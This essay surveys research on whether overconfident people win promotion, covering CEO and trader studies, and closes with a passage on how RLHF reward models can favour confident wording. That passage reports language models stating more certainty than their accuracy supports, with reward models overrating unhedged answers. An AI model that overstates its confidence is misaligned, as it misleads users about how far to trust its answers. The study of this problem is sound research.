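The better a manager's results, the more the board suspects overconfidence. It should even think slightly less of a manager who scores 5 than of one who scores 4. But when choosing between a manager who scores 4 and one who scores 2, it should still choose the 4, despite knowing that this manager is probably overconfident.

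### Why some overconfidence can help a chief executive

Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they want the firm to make any investment with a positive expected profit. A chief executive's job and reputation depend on one company, so he may turn down good investments because they are risky. Goel and Thakor find that overconfidence can correct this caution up to a point.

Suppose the average project loses $1 million, and the chief executive's own estimate of a project's profit deserves as much weight as that average. A project he estimates will make $5 million then has an expected profit of $2 million, halfway between the two figures. Shareholders should want all projects he estimates will make more than $1 million, because their expected profit is positive. But if he needs an expected profit of $2 million to make up for the risk to himself, he will approve only projects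 he estimates will make more than $5 million.

An overconfident chief executive gives his own estimates too much weight. He also underestimates how much uncertainty remains, so he requires less profit to make up for it.

| Weight on own estimate | Expected profit required | Approves projects estimated above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (underconfident) | $3 million | $15 million |
| 50% (correct) | $2 million | $5 million |
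| 75% | $1 million | $1.7 million |
| 90% | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |

The chief executive who uses a weight of 75% misses few good projects and serves shareholders better than one who judges his information correctly. With a weight of 90%, he also approves projects he values at between $0.6 million and $1 million, which lose money on average. A chief executive who judged his information correctly and didn't mind risk at all would approve every project above $1 million and none below it. Overconfidence therefore differs from being less afraid of risk, as Goel and Thakor also find.

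In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information, because they already trust their estimates and see little reason to improve them.

The board in the model fires chief executives at both extremes of confidence, which leaves the moderately overconfident in charge. In the example, the underconfident chief executive would turn down nearly everything, and one who gave his own estimate a weight of 90% or more would waste money. Consistent with the model, *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* reports that firms replace fired chief executives with rational ones but replace retiring ones with people of the same type.

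However, a board can make its chief executive bolder without choosing an overconfident one. It could keep someone who judges risks correctly and change their pay so that they lose less when a sensible risk goes wrong.

### Winning promotion by working harder

Overconfident people may also win promotion by working harder. Overconfidence here means overestimating one's own ability, not overprecision about a project.

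*Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted?* (Santos-Pinto, 2022) models two equally able workers who compete for one prize. Each worker's output is effort plus luck. One worker overestimates how much his effort produces, and his rival knows this. The first worker's overconfidence raises his chance of winning if it is slight but lowers it if it is large.

The table shows one case, in which the difference between the two workers' luck has a standard deviation of 1, the prize is worth 2, and an effort of *a* costs *a*²/2.

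| Output he expects per unit of effort (really 1) | His effort | Rival's effort | Chance he thinks he has | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 62% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 75% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 85% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 93% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 98% | 41% |

A worker who slightly overrates his effort works harder because he thinks each extra hour achieves more, but if he greatly overrates it, he relaxes because he thinks he has almost won the promotion already.

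The benefit disappears if he overrates something that doesn't depend on effort. Santos-Pinto shows that a worker who believes he has a head start always works less than his rival and is less likely to win. With the table's numbers, an imaginary head start of 0.5 would cut his chance of winning from 50% to 47%. Underconfident workers, too, are always less likely to win.

*Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2025) adds a firm that chooses whom to promote and outside employers that bid for the workers. Output depends on effort multiplied by ability, and workers also learn by working. The firm infers each worker's ability from their output and promotes whoever will be more productive. Outside employers see only who got the promotion.

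The overconfident worker in this model works harder, wins promotion more often and earns more. In one numerical example, he has a 53.2% chance of promotion but thinks it is 69.8%. If he wins, his expected ability is 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.677 for his rival if she wins. The rival needs enough extra ability to make up for what he has learned by working harder, so her promotion is better evidence of talent. But the firm isn't making a mistake by promoting him, because his extra experience makes him slightly more productive than she would be.

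The overconfident worker doesn't always gain from his overconfidence, because the extra effort he puts in can outweigh his better chance of promotion. When Bastani and colleagues changed their model so that workers learn less from effort, his chance of promotion fell to 51.1%, and he ended up slightly worse off than if neither worker had been overconfident. If effort adds to ability instead of multiplying it, both workers put in the same effort and he has no advantage.

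Careers usually involve several promotions, and overconfidence can have different effects at each. In *Overconfidence and Strategic Behavior in Elimination Contests*, Chen and Santos-Pinto (2025) study a contest in which four equally able managers compete in two semifinals and a final. One of them overestimates his chances, and the others know it. He works less than his opponent in the final because he thinks he is ahead. But expecting to do well in the final makes reaching it seem more valuable, so he may work harder in the semifinal. He is the most likely to win the contest only if effort matters a lot, the winner gets much more than the runner-up, and his overconfidence is fairly small. Chen and Santos-Pinto suggest that very high pay for chief executives may therefore help overconfident managers rise by encouraging them to work harder early in their careers.

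These models are less relevant to a client than the risk calculation. They show how people who overrate themselves could get ahead, but Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overprecision don't always go together. Bastani and colleagues briefly consider a worker who is overprecise about his own ability, and conclude that he might work either more or less than his rival, depending on how ability is distributed. The advantage is also small, at most 7 points in either numerical example, whereas risk-taking more than tripled the overconfident share of those promoted at a cutoff of 2.

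### Do overconfident managers really take more risk?

The risk calculation assumes that overconfident managers choose riskier projects, but some kinds of overconfidence could lead them to choose safer ones. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, model two people who each choose a high or low level of risk, see each other's choice, and then decide how hard to work. If both are rational and equally able, they choose high risk, because luck then matters more and neither has to work as hard. If both greatly overrate their ability, they choose low risk.

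Someone who thinks he is the better player doesn't want luck to decide the contest. Suppose he expects to beat his rival by 1 point on average. If the difference in their luck has a standard deviation of 1 point, he thinks he has an 84% chance of winning, compared with 69% if it is 2 points. But a player who is only slightly overconfident still chooses high risk, because he would have to work harder in a contest that depended less on luck.

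If the ordinary managers in the first table had a standard deviation of 2 and the overconfident ones had 1, fewer than 4% of those promoted at a cutoff of 2 would be overconfident. So the result depends on which mistake people make. Managers underestimate a project's risk in Goel and Thakor's model and overestimate themselves in Jacober and Santos-Pinto's. A real manager may do both, and we can't tell from theory which mistake will matter more.

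The calculation also assumes that ordinary managers take less risk than overconfident ones. In Goel and Thakor's model they do, because they dislike risk and see it accurately. But a manager who badly wants promotion may take a gamble knowing how risky it is, just as a contestant may knowingly submit an extreme forecast. If every ordinary manager did this, both groups would have a standard deviation of 2 and the overconfident share would stay at 20%. The firm would still promote lucky gamblers, but most of them would have known the risk they were taking.

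### What a board could do about it

A board that could see how much risk each manager had taken would promote far fewer overconfident managers. In the example where ability varies, it would estimate an ability of only 0.8 from a result of 4 on an overconfident manager's risky project, because luck probably accounts for most of that result. It would estimate an ability of 1 from a result of 2 on an ordinary project. If it promoted the 5% of managers with the highest estimated ability after one project, only about 3% of those promoted would be overconfident, compared with 48% if it went by results alone.

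How well a board can judge the risk a manager took depends on the business. Jacober and Santos-Pinto point out that mutual funds disclose their holdings, so an employer can estimate how much risk a fund manager is taking. Once a new product has succeeded, it is much harder to estimate how likely it was to fail, especially if the main source is the manager who thought it was safe.

Firing people who fail is easier, but it has less effect on promotions. In the first example, 64% of the managers with results below −2 are overconfident too. Firing them would leave fewer overconfident managers in the middle ranks, but it wouldn't change who had scored above 2 that year. To affect promotions, the board has to count a manager's past failures against later successes. If it promotes people who score above 2 this year only when they scored above −1 in each of the previous four years, the overconfident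 share of those promoted falls from 64% to 44%. The board would have to require about ten such years to reduce it to 20%, and many managers change jobs sooner than that.

The board could also judge decisions instead of outcomes, by asking whether a project was a good bet given what the manager knew at the time. This would remove the advantage of lucky risk-taking if the board had its own estimate of the risk. If it relied on the manager's estimate, a reckless project would look prudent, because an overconfident manager would sincerely describe it as prudent.

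The manager's own estimates are more useful if the board collects them in advance and checks them later. If a manager gives 90% ranges for 20 projects but thinks the standard deviation is half its true value, about 12 results should fall inside his ranges instead of 18, which is usually enough to notice. But if the board uses these records to decide promotions, managers can protect themselves by giving very wide ranges, so the board would need a proper scoring rule, which also penalizes unnecessary width. Ranking managers by that score to fill a single post would bring back the incentives of a forecasting contest, so a minimum standard would be safer.

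## Evidence from executives, managers and traders

Some researchers have collected ranges like these from people who had already risen to senior posts. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey report ten years of surveys in which financial executives at American companies forecast the stock market's return over the next year and gave a range they were 80% sure would contain it. Only 36% of the more than 13,300 ranges did. If the executives' errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain the return 80% of the time.

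Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so the surveys tested forecasts against only about 40 returns, several of them affected by the crash of 2008. But even if every range had missed the return in five of the quarters, only about 41% of the ranges in the other quarters would have contained it. Ben-David and colleagues also find that executives who gave narrow ranges for the market tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects, and that their companies tended to invest more.

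These surveys show that people near the top are overprecise, but not why. Companies may have selected them for it, they may have learned it from their successes on the job, or overprecise people may be more likely to seek promotion.

### Executives who keep their stock options

Few companies ask their managers for ranges, so researchers usually infer confidence from what executives do with their own money. The best-known measure, from Malmendier and Tate, uses stock options, which let an executive buy company shares at a fixed price. If that price is $30 and the shares now trade at $51, an executive who exercises an option and sells the share makes $21. If she waits, she may make more, but she may also lose the $21. Her salary and reputation already depend on this one company, so she has good reason to take the money and invest it elsewhere.

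According to *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, Malmendier and Tate call a chief executive overconfident if she keeps her options when the share price is more than 67% above the fixed price at which she can buy shares. The executive in the example would count as overconfident if she waited to exercise her options.

But she might have other reasons to wait. She may know something good about the company that investors don't. Researchers can test for this by checking whether waiting earns more on average than selling and buying an index fund. She may also be rich enough not to mind the risk, want to postpone a tax bill, or worry that investors will take a sale as a bad sign. Or her board may expect her to hold shares.

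Even if none of these applies, the measure captures optimism about the company, not overprecision. Campbell and colleagues, who use a similar measure, call it optimism.

Estimates of how many chief executives are overconfident also vary widely. Malmendier and Tate used press coverage from 1980 to 1994 and classed 895 out of 1,200 as overconfident, or about 75%. Campbell and colleagues used option records from 1992 to 2006 and classed 34% of 3,352 as overconfident. The studies used different samples and also measured different things, since a chief executive who sounds sure in interviews may still sell her options as soon as she can.

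### Which executives get the top job

In *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014) used senior executives' decisions to hold on to their options as a measure of confidence. For 1,907 of 3,188 internal chief executive appointments between 1994 and 2011, they compared the person promoted with other executives at the same company. Executives who had held on to their options before the appointment were more likely to get the job, after adjusting for tenure, position and pay.

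This is some of the most direct evidence for selection. The executives were confident before they became chief executive, so the job can't have caused their confidence. The candidates also all worked for the same company, so a rising share price can't easily explain the result.

But an executive who knows she is next in line may keep her options because she expects to run the company well, or because selling would look disloyal. The comparison also doesn't show how the executives reached the shortlist or why boards chose them. Some may have become overconfident through earlier successes, and others may have pushed themselves forward. A board could pick overconfident people just by picking those with the best results, as in the promotion models, but it might also like their manner.

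*Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* examines 356 firings and 707 retirements of chief executives between 1992 and 2010. Overconfident managers were again more likely to become chief executive, and overconfident chief executives were more likely to be fired than those the study classed as rational. Boards tended to replace fired chief executives with rational ones, but this tendency was weaker when they promoted someone from inside the company. This may be because chief executives hire people like themselves, so a board that wants a different kind of leader may not find one inside the company.

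The switch to rational successors may partly reflect how overconfidence is measured. Boards often fire a chief executive after the share price has fallen, when it is less likely to be far enough above the options' fixed price for anyone to show overconfidence by keeping them. The pattern also may not hold everywhere, since Choi and colleagues found in an international sample that overconfident chief executives tended to follow other overconfident ones.

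### When an overconfident leader helps

Banerjee and colleagues found that companies that appointed overconfident chief executives performed, on average, neither better nor worse than companies that appointed others. If boards were simply being fooled, the companies with overconfident appointees should have done worse. The researchers measured performance by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Larger, lower-risk companies gained from having an overconfident chief executive. Assets and patents also grew faster at companies with overconfident appointees.

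Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a sluggish company may need someone willing to take risks. This fits Goel and Thakor's model, in which moderate overconfidence offsets a chief executive's excessive caution. However, a board that has decided to overhaul a company may change its strategy, budget and pay when it replaces the leader, so any gain that follows may not be due to the new leader's overconfidence.

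The evidence on boards' motives is mixed. Slow-growing, less innovative companies were more likely to choose overconfident executives, which makes sense if those companies benefit most from them. But companies with busy directors, directors who were hard to remove, or a history of acquisitions were also more likely to choose them. Banerjee and colleagues expected that appointments by such boards might destroy value, but found no significant loss or gain.

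*Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, in contrast, finds that innovative industries have more overconfident chief executives, and that more of them stay until retirement. This and the earlier finding can both be true, because innovative industries may attract confident managers at every level. Many chief executives there would then be overconfident even if boards don't favor the most confident candidate.

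Other work by Malmendier and Tate links overconfidence to overinvestment and to more mergers and acquisitions. In *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, overinvestment fell significantly after a board fired an overconfident chief executive but not after one retired. However, a company in enough trouble to fire its chief executive might have cut spending anyway.

### Store managers who misremember their rankings

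Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied whether feedback corrects overconfidence in about 230 managers at a chain of food and beverage stores. Every quarter the company ranked the managers on profit, sales growth, customer service and a regional manager's evaluation, and sent everyone the full table. The median bonus was 22% of base salary, and bonuses ranged from about 13% for the bottom fifth of managers to 36% for the top fifth, so managers had good reason to read the table.

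Huffman and colleagues asked the managers how they would rank in the next tournament and compared the answers with predictions based on past rankings. By this standard, 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% underconfident. On average, they placed themselves half a quintile, or a tenth of the ranking, too high. This is overplacement rather than overprecision. Managers who had been through many tournaments were just as overconfident as the rest.

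A manager might have known something that the past rankings didn't show, such as that a strong new assistant was about to start. To account for this, Huffman and colleagues modeled a rational manager with private information, and let that information take whatever form fitted best. The model still couldn't reproduce the managers' predictions, but it came much closer when they added biased memory.

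Researchers asked managers to recall how they had ranked in an earlier quarter, about two months after the company had sent out the results. Managers who had ranked at the very top remembered their rank well. The others made many mistakes, mostly in their own favor, and those with the most flattering memories also tended to make overconfident predictions.

The managers may have forgotten bad results because they wanted to think well of themselves. But their confidence could also have distorted their memories, since a manager who has forgotten his rank and believes he is good will guess that he ranked well, even if he has no wish to flatter himself. Either way, sending out the table didn't correct the managers' beliefs, so a company might do better to show them their rank from last quarter when it asks for a forecast.

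The study shows that learning on the job doesn't reliably cure overconfidence. It can't show whether the company had selected overconfident people as managers, because all the participants were already managers. It also doesn't follow the same people from their first tournament to their twentieth, so if the more modest managers tended to quit, the experienced ones would look overconfident even if individuals had learned something.

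The overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, so a company that judged managers only by their results would have little reason to remove them. But they hired fewer assistant managers and, in an experiment on delegation, gave employees less discretion.

### Managers who put themselves forward

People usually have to want a management job before a firm can promote them. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024), in *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, tested what happens when managers are chosen only by how much they want the job. They brought 555 people to a laboratory at the University of Essex and asked each how much they wanted to be a manager, from 1 to 10. In 20 randomly chosen sessions, the people who most wanted the job became managers, while in the other 19 a lottery decided. Participants didn't know which rule applied when they answered.

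In each of four eight-minute rounds, each manager led a new team of two workers through numerical, spatial and verbal problems. The manager decided who worked on which type of problem. The team's score was its lowest score among the three types, so the manager had to notice which type was falling behind and move workers to it.

Teams led by volunteers scored 0.125 standard deviations lower than teams led by lottery winners, or about 0.10 lower after adjusting for skills and other differences. The gap is small, since a randomly chosen team with a lottery manager would beat one with a volunteer about 53% of the time. The unadjusted estimate is also uncertain (p = 0.09), with a 95% interval from 0.27 worse to 0.02 better. The true interval is probably a bit wider, because Weidmann and colleagues treated the 728 team results as independent, although each manager produced about four of them. The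 experiment gives fairly good evidence that volunteers were not better than lottery winners, but weaker evidence that they were worse.

Weidmann and colleagues attribute the volunteers' results partly to overconfidence. After the last round, the researchers asked people whether they had done better or worse than their peers, and compared the answers with each person's estimated contribution to their teams. People who wanted to be in charge were 0.41 standard deviations more overconfident. Overconfident managers also did worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

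That part of the analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't show that overconfidence made anyone a worse manager. The experimenters randomly assigned the rule for choosing managers, not confidence. The estimate of a manager's contribution came from only four teams and left out the manager's own skill at the problems. A manager who was good at the problems might have been right to think she had done well and still have counted as overconfident.

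Extraversion and a liking for risk were also among the traits most strongly associated with wanting to be a manager. The rules may have contributed to the link with risk, since managers earned a bonus that depended on results while workers got a fixed payment. Risk-takers may therefore be overrepresented among the candidates before a promotion contest begins.

In the published version, *How do you identify a good manager?* (2026), Weidmann and colleagues report that people who managed well in the laboratory also received more promotions in their real jobs. Firms therefore seem to recognize some managerial skill rather than simply appointing whoever is keenest, and self-nomination may do less damage when they check it against other evidence. Weidmann and colleagues estimate that testing candidates on allocating workers to tasks would have produced much better managers than choosing volunteers.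 The test may have worked so well because it resembled the managers' job in the experiment.

### Men, women and promotion

If overconfidence helps people get promoted, it could contribute to the shortage of women in senior posts, because many studies find that men are more overconfident. The effect seems modest. *Overconfidence and Gender Equality in the Labor Market* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2023) cites an estimate by Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure that men's overconfidence could explain as much as 5 to 11% of the gender gap in top jobs. If men were 10 percentage points more likely than women to hold such a job, overconfidence would account for at most about one point of that gap.

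Some of the effect may come from who chooses to compete. Niederle and Vesterlund found in an experiment that men were almost twice as likely as women to choose pay that depended on beating others. They attributed the gap to overconfidence and a taste for competition, but van Veldhuizen later found that overconfidence and attitudes to risk explained it. In the Essex experiment, women rated their wish to manage about half a point lower than men with similar skills and personalities, though the difference could have been due to chance. Among managers picked by lottery, women did not perform significantly worse than men.

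There is less evidence that employers reward men's confidence for its own sake. Azmat and Ferrer found that the gap between male and female lawyers in making partner was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for performance. Confidence could still have an indirect effect, because a lawyer who overrates himself may work longer hours or pursue more clients, and his firm will record the result as performance.

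### Traders who learn too much from success

Winning can also cause overconfidence. In *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001), Gervais and Odean model traders who don't know how good they are and judge it from their results. The traders take too much credit for their successes, so they raise their opinion of their own ability too far after a good year.

For example, suppose skilled traders have a good year 60% of the time and unskilled traders 40% of the time, and half of new traders are skilled. After a good year, a trader should multiply the odds that he is skilled by 1.5, which is 60% divided by 40%. A biased trader multiplies them by 1.8. After a bad year, both multiply the odds by two thirds.

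| Good years out of four | Correct chance of being skilled | Biased trader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 31% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 59% |
| 3 | 69% | 80% |
| 4 | 84% | 91% |

A trader with no good years has no success to take too much credit for, so he estimates his chance of being skilled correctly. A trader with three good years overestimates it by about 10 percentage points. If the bank promotes everyone with at least three good years, its senior traders will be more overconfident than the others, even though all the traders began with the same accurate belief and the same bias. A researcher who surveyed the senior traders could not tell whether this had happened or the bank had selected people who were overconfident from the start.

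In Gervais and Odean's model, overconfidence tends to rise early in a career and then fall, because traders eventually learn from a long record how good they are. But a strong enough bias can prevent this learning. If the trader in the example were unskilled and multiplied the odds by 1.9 instead of 1.8, he would tend to grow more certain of his skill the longer he traded, despite failing in 60% of years.

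### Overconfident currency dealers stay in the market

*Survival of Overconfidence in Currency Markets* (Oberlechner and Osler, 2012) found that dealers who trade currencies for banks underestimated uncertainty, which is overprecision, and overestimated their own success. The paper also tested whether the market drives out overconfident dealers. Economists have often argued that it does, because traders who overrate what they know should trade too much and lose money. Senior dealers would then be less overconfident than junior ones, but the paper found no difference between them.

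According to the earlier version, *Overconfidence in Currency Markets* (2009), this was true whether Oberlechner and Osler measured experience by age, years of trading or rank. The dealers got daily feedback and had strong reasons to be accurate. They could lose their jobs over bad results, and their annual bonuses, which depended largely on their trading profits, typically exceeded $100,000.

The result counts against the idea that losses drive overconfident dealers out. It also counts against the theory that promotion favors them, since the higher ranks should then have been more overconfident. But Oberlechner and Osler compared different people at different career stages, so opposing effects could have canceled out. Suppose half of 100 new dealers are overconfident. Over the years, ten of those 50 stop being overconfident, leaving 40 overconfident dealers and 60 others. If 20 of the others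 then quit because of stress, half of the remaining 80 are overconfident, the same share as at the start.

Selection for overconfidence may also happen before anyone starts trading. One trading manager told the researchers that people without great self-confidence don't make good traders. If managers hire on that belief, or if less confident people choose calmer work, new traders will already be overconfident and promotion may add little further selection.

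*Financial Professionals' Overconfidence* gives results closer to Gervais and Odean's model. It compares how forecasters thought they ranked among their peers with how they actually ranked. They were moderately overconfident on average, though many were underconfident. Overconfidence was lower among more experienced forecasters and higher among those with recent successes. The results may differ from those for the currency dealers partly because the dealers' overprecision is harder to unlearn than an inflated view of one's rank. But the dealers also overrated their success, so this can't fully explain the difference. Neither study followed people through their careers, which would be necessary to separate learning from selection.

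### Rankings and risk among finance professionals

Traders may also gamble knowingly, to improve their rank. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel tested this in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (2018), with 657 finance professionals and 432 students who made a series of investment decisions. Professionals who had fallen behind took more risk when the experimenters ranked them, even when their rank didn't affect their pay. Students took more risk only when there was prize money for ranking well.

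The experimenters decided who would be ranked, so they could show that the ranking itself, rather than differences in who chose to work in finance, caused the extra risk-taking. They couldn't show why professionals cared about rank when students didn't. Finance may attract people who hate to lose, or people may learn to hate losing after years of league tables and bonuses.

An employer who wants to reduce such gambling could stop showing traders how they rank. That would do little to restrain an overconfident trader, because he doesn't think he is gambling.

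## Whether training AI on human approval rewards confident wording

Developers of AI chatbots also select winners, but they compare answers instead of people. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers people would probably choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the people comparing answers prefer confident wording, the reward model can learn to score it higher, and the language model can learn to use it.

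### How training can amplify a slight preference

Suppose raters see two answers that are equally good, except that one begins "The answer is" and the other "I think the answer is". They choose the first 60% of the time. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

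A 60% chance means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the confident answer's score has to be higher by ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The training then maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model's original answers. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution, in which the trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to

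(original probability) × e^(score / β),

where β is the weight on the penalty. If β is 0.1, the training raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. A model that started out using the two wordings equally often would end up using the confident one 58 times for every time it hedged.

The table shows how often the trained model would use the confident wording, again starting from even odds.

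| Raters choose the confident wording | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% of the time | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model would reproduce the raters' preferences, but a smaller weight makes it almost always give the answer they slightly prefer.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that training reaches the best possible balance of score and penalty. Real training usually stops well before that point, and a reward model may exaggerate the raters' preference or miss it.

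The effect would be weaker if raters caught confident mistakes. Suppose the model gets a type of question wrong 40% of the time, and raters notice half of those errors. When they notice one, they prefer the hedged wording at the same 60% rate. Confident wording loses 0.41 points on 20% of answers and gains 0.41 on the rest, so it gains 0.24 on average. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds would still reach about 11 to 1 in favor of confident wording.

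### Selecting answers instead of advisors

Developers can also use a reward model without further training the language model. The language model writes several answers, and the user receives the one that the reward model scores highest. If half of a model's answers are confidently worded, four attempts will include at least one confident answer 94% of the time. When the four are otherwise equally good, the user will see the most confident one if the reward model favors confidence even slightly.

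This is the selection route from competition to overconfidence, except that people are selecting answers instead of advisors. It works without changing the language model or requiring it to try to impress anyone. RLHF goes further by adjusting the model to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. The result may more closely resemble the habit that Van Zant suspects in human advisors, since the model will keep its confident wording even with a user who would prefer a hedge.

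A trained model can state more confidence than its own computation supports without any intent to mislead. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces stated confidence to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is right, although other parts of the model do track this. Adjusting only the ten most influential components improved calibration considerably. A gap between private evidence and stated confidence would suggest strategic exaggeration in a human advisor, but in a language model it may only mean that the parts that track correctness have little influence on the parts that set stated confidence.

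### What raters choose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, checked whether raters preferred confident wording in four datasets used to train an openly available reward model. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. But raters didn't favor expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", which were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

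Raters who merely dislike hedging still reward confidence, because people treat an answer without a hedge as confident. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people to decide whether to rely on an AI's answers to hard trivia questions after seeing only the opening words. Participants relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with emphatic ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

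However, the raters' preference for plain texts was much weaker than 60%. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means hedged texts won 91 times for every 100 times plain texts won, raters chose the plain text about 52% of the time, as in the first row of the table.

Raters may also have rejected some hedged texts because they were wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers and 32% of the hedged ones were correct, so a rater who judged only correctness would have rejected hedged answers more often. A cleaner test would show raters the same answer with and without the hedge. Raters would probably still dislike hedging somewhat, since human clients also gave lower ratings to advisors who began with "I am not sure but".

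### What reward models score highly

Researchers can run that cleaner test on reward models, which can score any number of versions of an answer. Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model from their study on questions about capital cities, each followed by an opening phrase. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but their actual preference was much weaker. Although part of the difference may come from scoring unfinished sentences, the result suggests that a reward model can greatly exaggerate the human preferences it is trained to predict.

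In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. They made two copies of each answer, adding a random high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. One reward model, ArmoRM, scored the high-confidence copy higher for 97% of the preferred answers, which is reasonable if those answers are good, but also for 87% of the rejected answers.

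Leng and colleagues also attached high confidence scores to the rejected answers and low ones to the preferred answers. ArmoRM then scored the rejected answer higher 59% of the time, compared with 8% when neither answer had a confidence score. The bias was weaker in a model trained with DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly instead of through a separate reward model. The DPO model favored the high-confidence copy for about 60% of both the preferred and the rejected answers.

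More recent reward models have the same weakness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader of a widely used ranking, on questions with known answers, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A good reward model should score correct answers above wrong ones however they are worded, and should score a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

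Puri and Prakash (2026) report a result in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that seems to conflict with this. They tested the same top-ranked reward model on 799 pairs of longer answers, one giving sound advice and the other harmful advice. The difference in scores was only weakly correlated (0.07) with the difference in the number of hedging words. If anything, answers with more hedges scored slightly higher.

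The two findings are compatible. In Puri and Prakash's pairs, one answer was dangerous, which probably outweighed any effect of wording. Their answers also had about three hedging words spread over a paragraph or more. A "might" in the middle of medical advice makes the advice more careful, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" at the start of a one-line answer casts doubt on the whole answer. Reward models may therefore discourage hedging mostly in short factual answers.

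Puri and Prakash also trained the reward model further on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which the preferred answer was the more polite one. The polite answers also happened to contain more hedges, and after this training the correlation between hedging and score rose to 0.26. So a reward model doesn't have to penalize hedging, and developers may be able to change how it treats hedges with fairly little data.

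### Confidence before and after training

Among the older models that Zhou and colleagues compared, those trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than uncertainty, while their base versions did the opposite. A GPT-3 model with only supervised fine-tuning resembled the base version, which suggests that RLHF caused the difference. Developers had noticed a similar change, and Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as one source on overconfidence after RLHF.

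Leng and colleagues then ran the training themselves on two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it was right. They write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but the error rose in only 11 of their 24 comparisons, including three of the 12 for the Llama model.

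Calibration often improved because the models became more accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, for example, the Llama model's accuracy on school math problems rose from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that estimate, stated confidence on the math problems rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. It rose in all 24 comparisons, but by only about one point on average, from roughly 94.5% to 95.6%. The models were so confident before RLHF that they had little room to become more so.

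In that training, nobody asked the models to state their confidence, so the reward model had no stated confidence to reward. In another run, which came closer to testing the link, Leng and colleagues added requests for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the uncorrected reward model. By the same estimate, the Llama model's average confidence rose from about 94% to 99%. On some tests it gave nearly every answer the maximum confidence score, so its confidence no longer helped to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The Mistral model's confidence rose only from about 95% to 97%.

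Lamparth and colleagues found no such increase when they trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the top-ranked reward model that Fein and colleagues had tested. After 600 steps of ordinary RLHF, its stated confidence was still about 80% and its accuracy hadn't changed. They used a penalty weight of only 0.02, so full optimization would have magnified even a tiny preference for confidence. Either training stopped far short of full optimization, or the reward model gave confidence little weight on the prompts they used. The model had also already been through instruction training, which may have had the same effect that RLHF would otherwise have had.

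These experiments used models far smaller than today's leading systems. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a single task involving the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a user would have learned more from stated confidence about which model had answered than about whether to trust the answer. But a test of finished models can't show which stage of training caused this.

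### Other sources of overconfidence

A model's overconfidence, like an advisor's, is weak evidence on its own that approval caused it. Leng and colleagues' models were already about 94% confident before RLHF, so most of their overconfidence must have come from earlier training.

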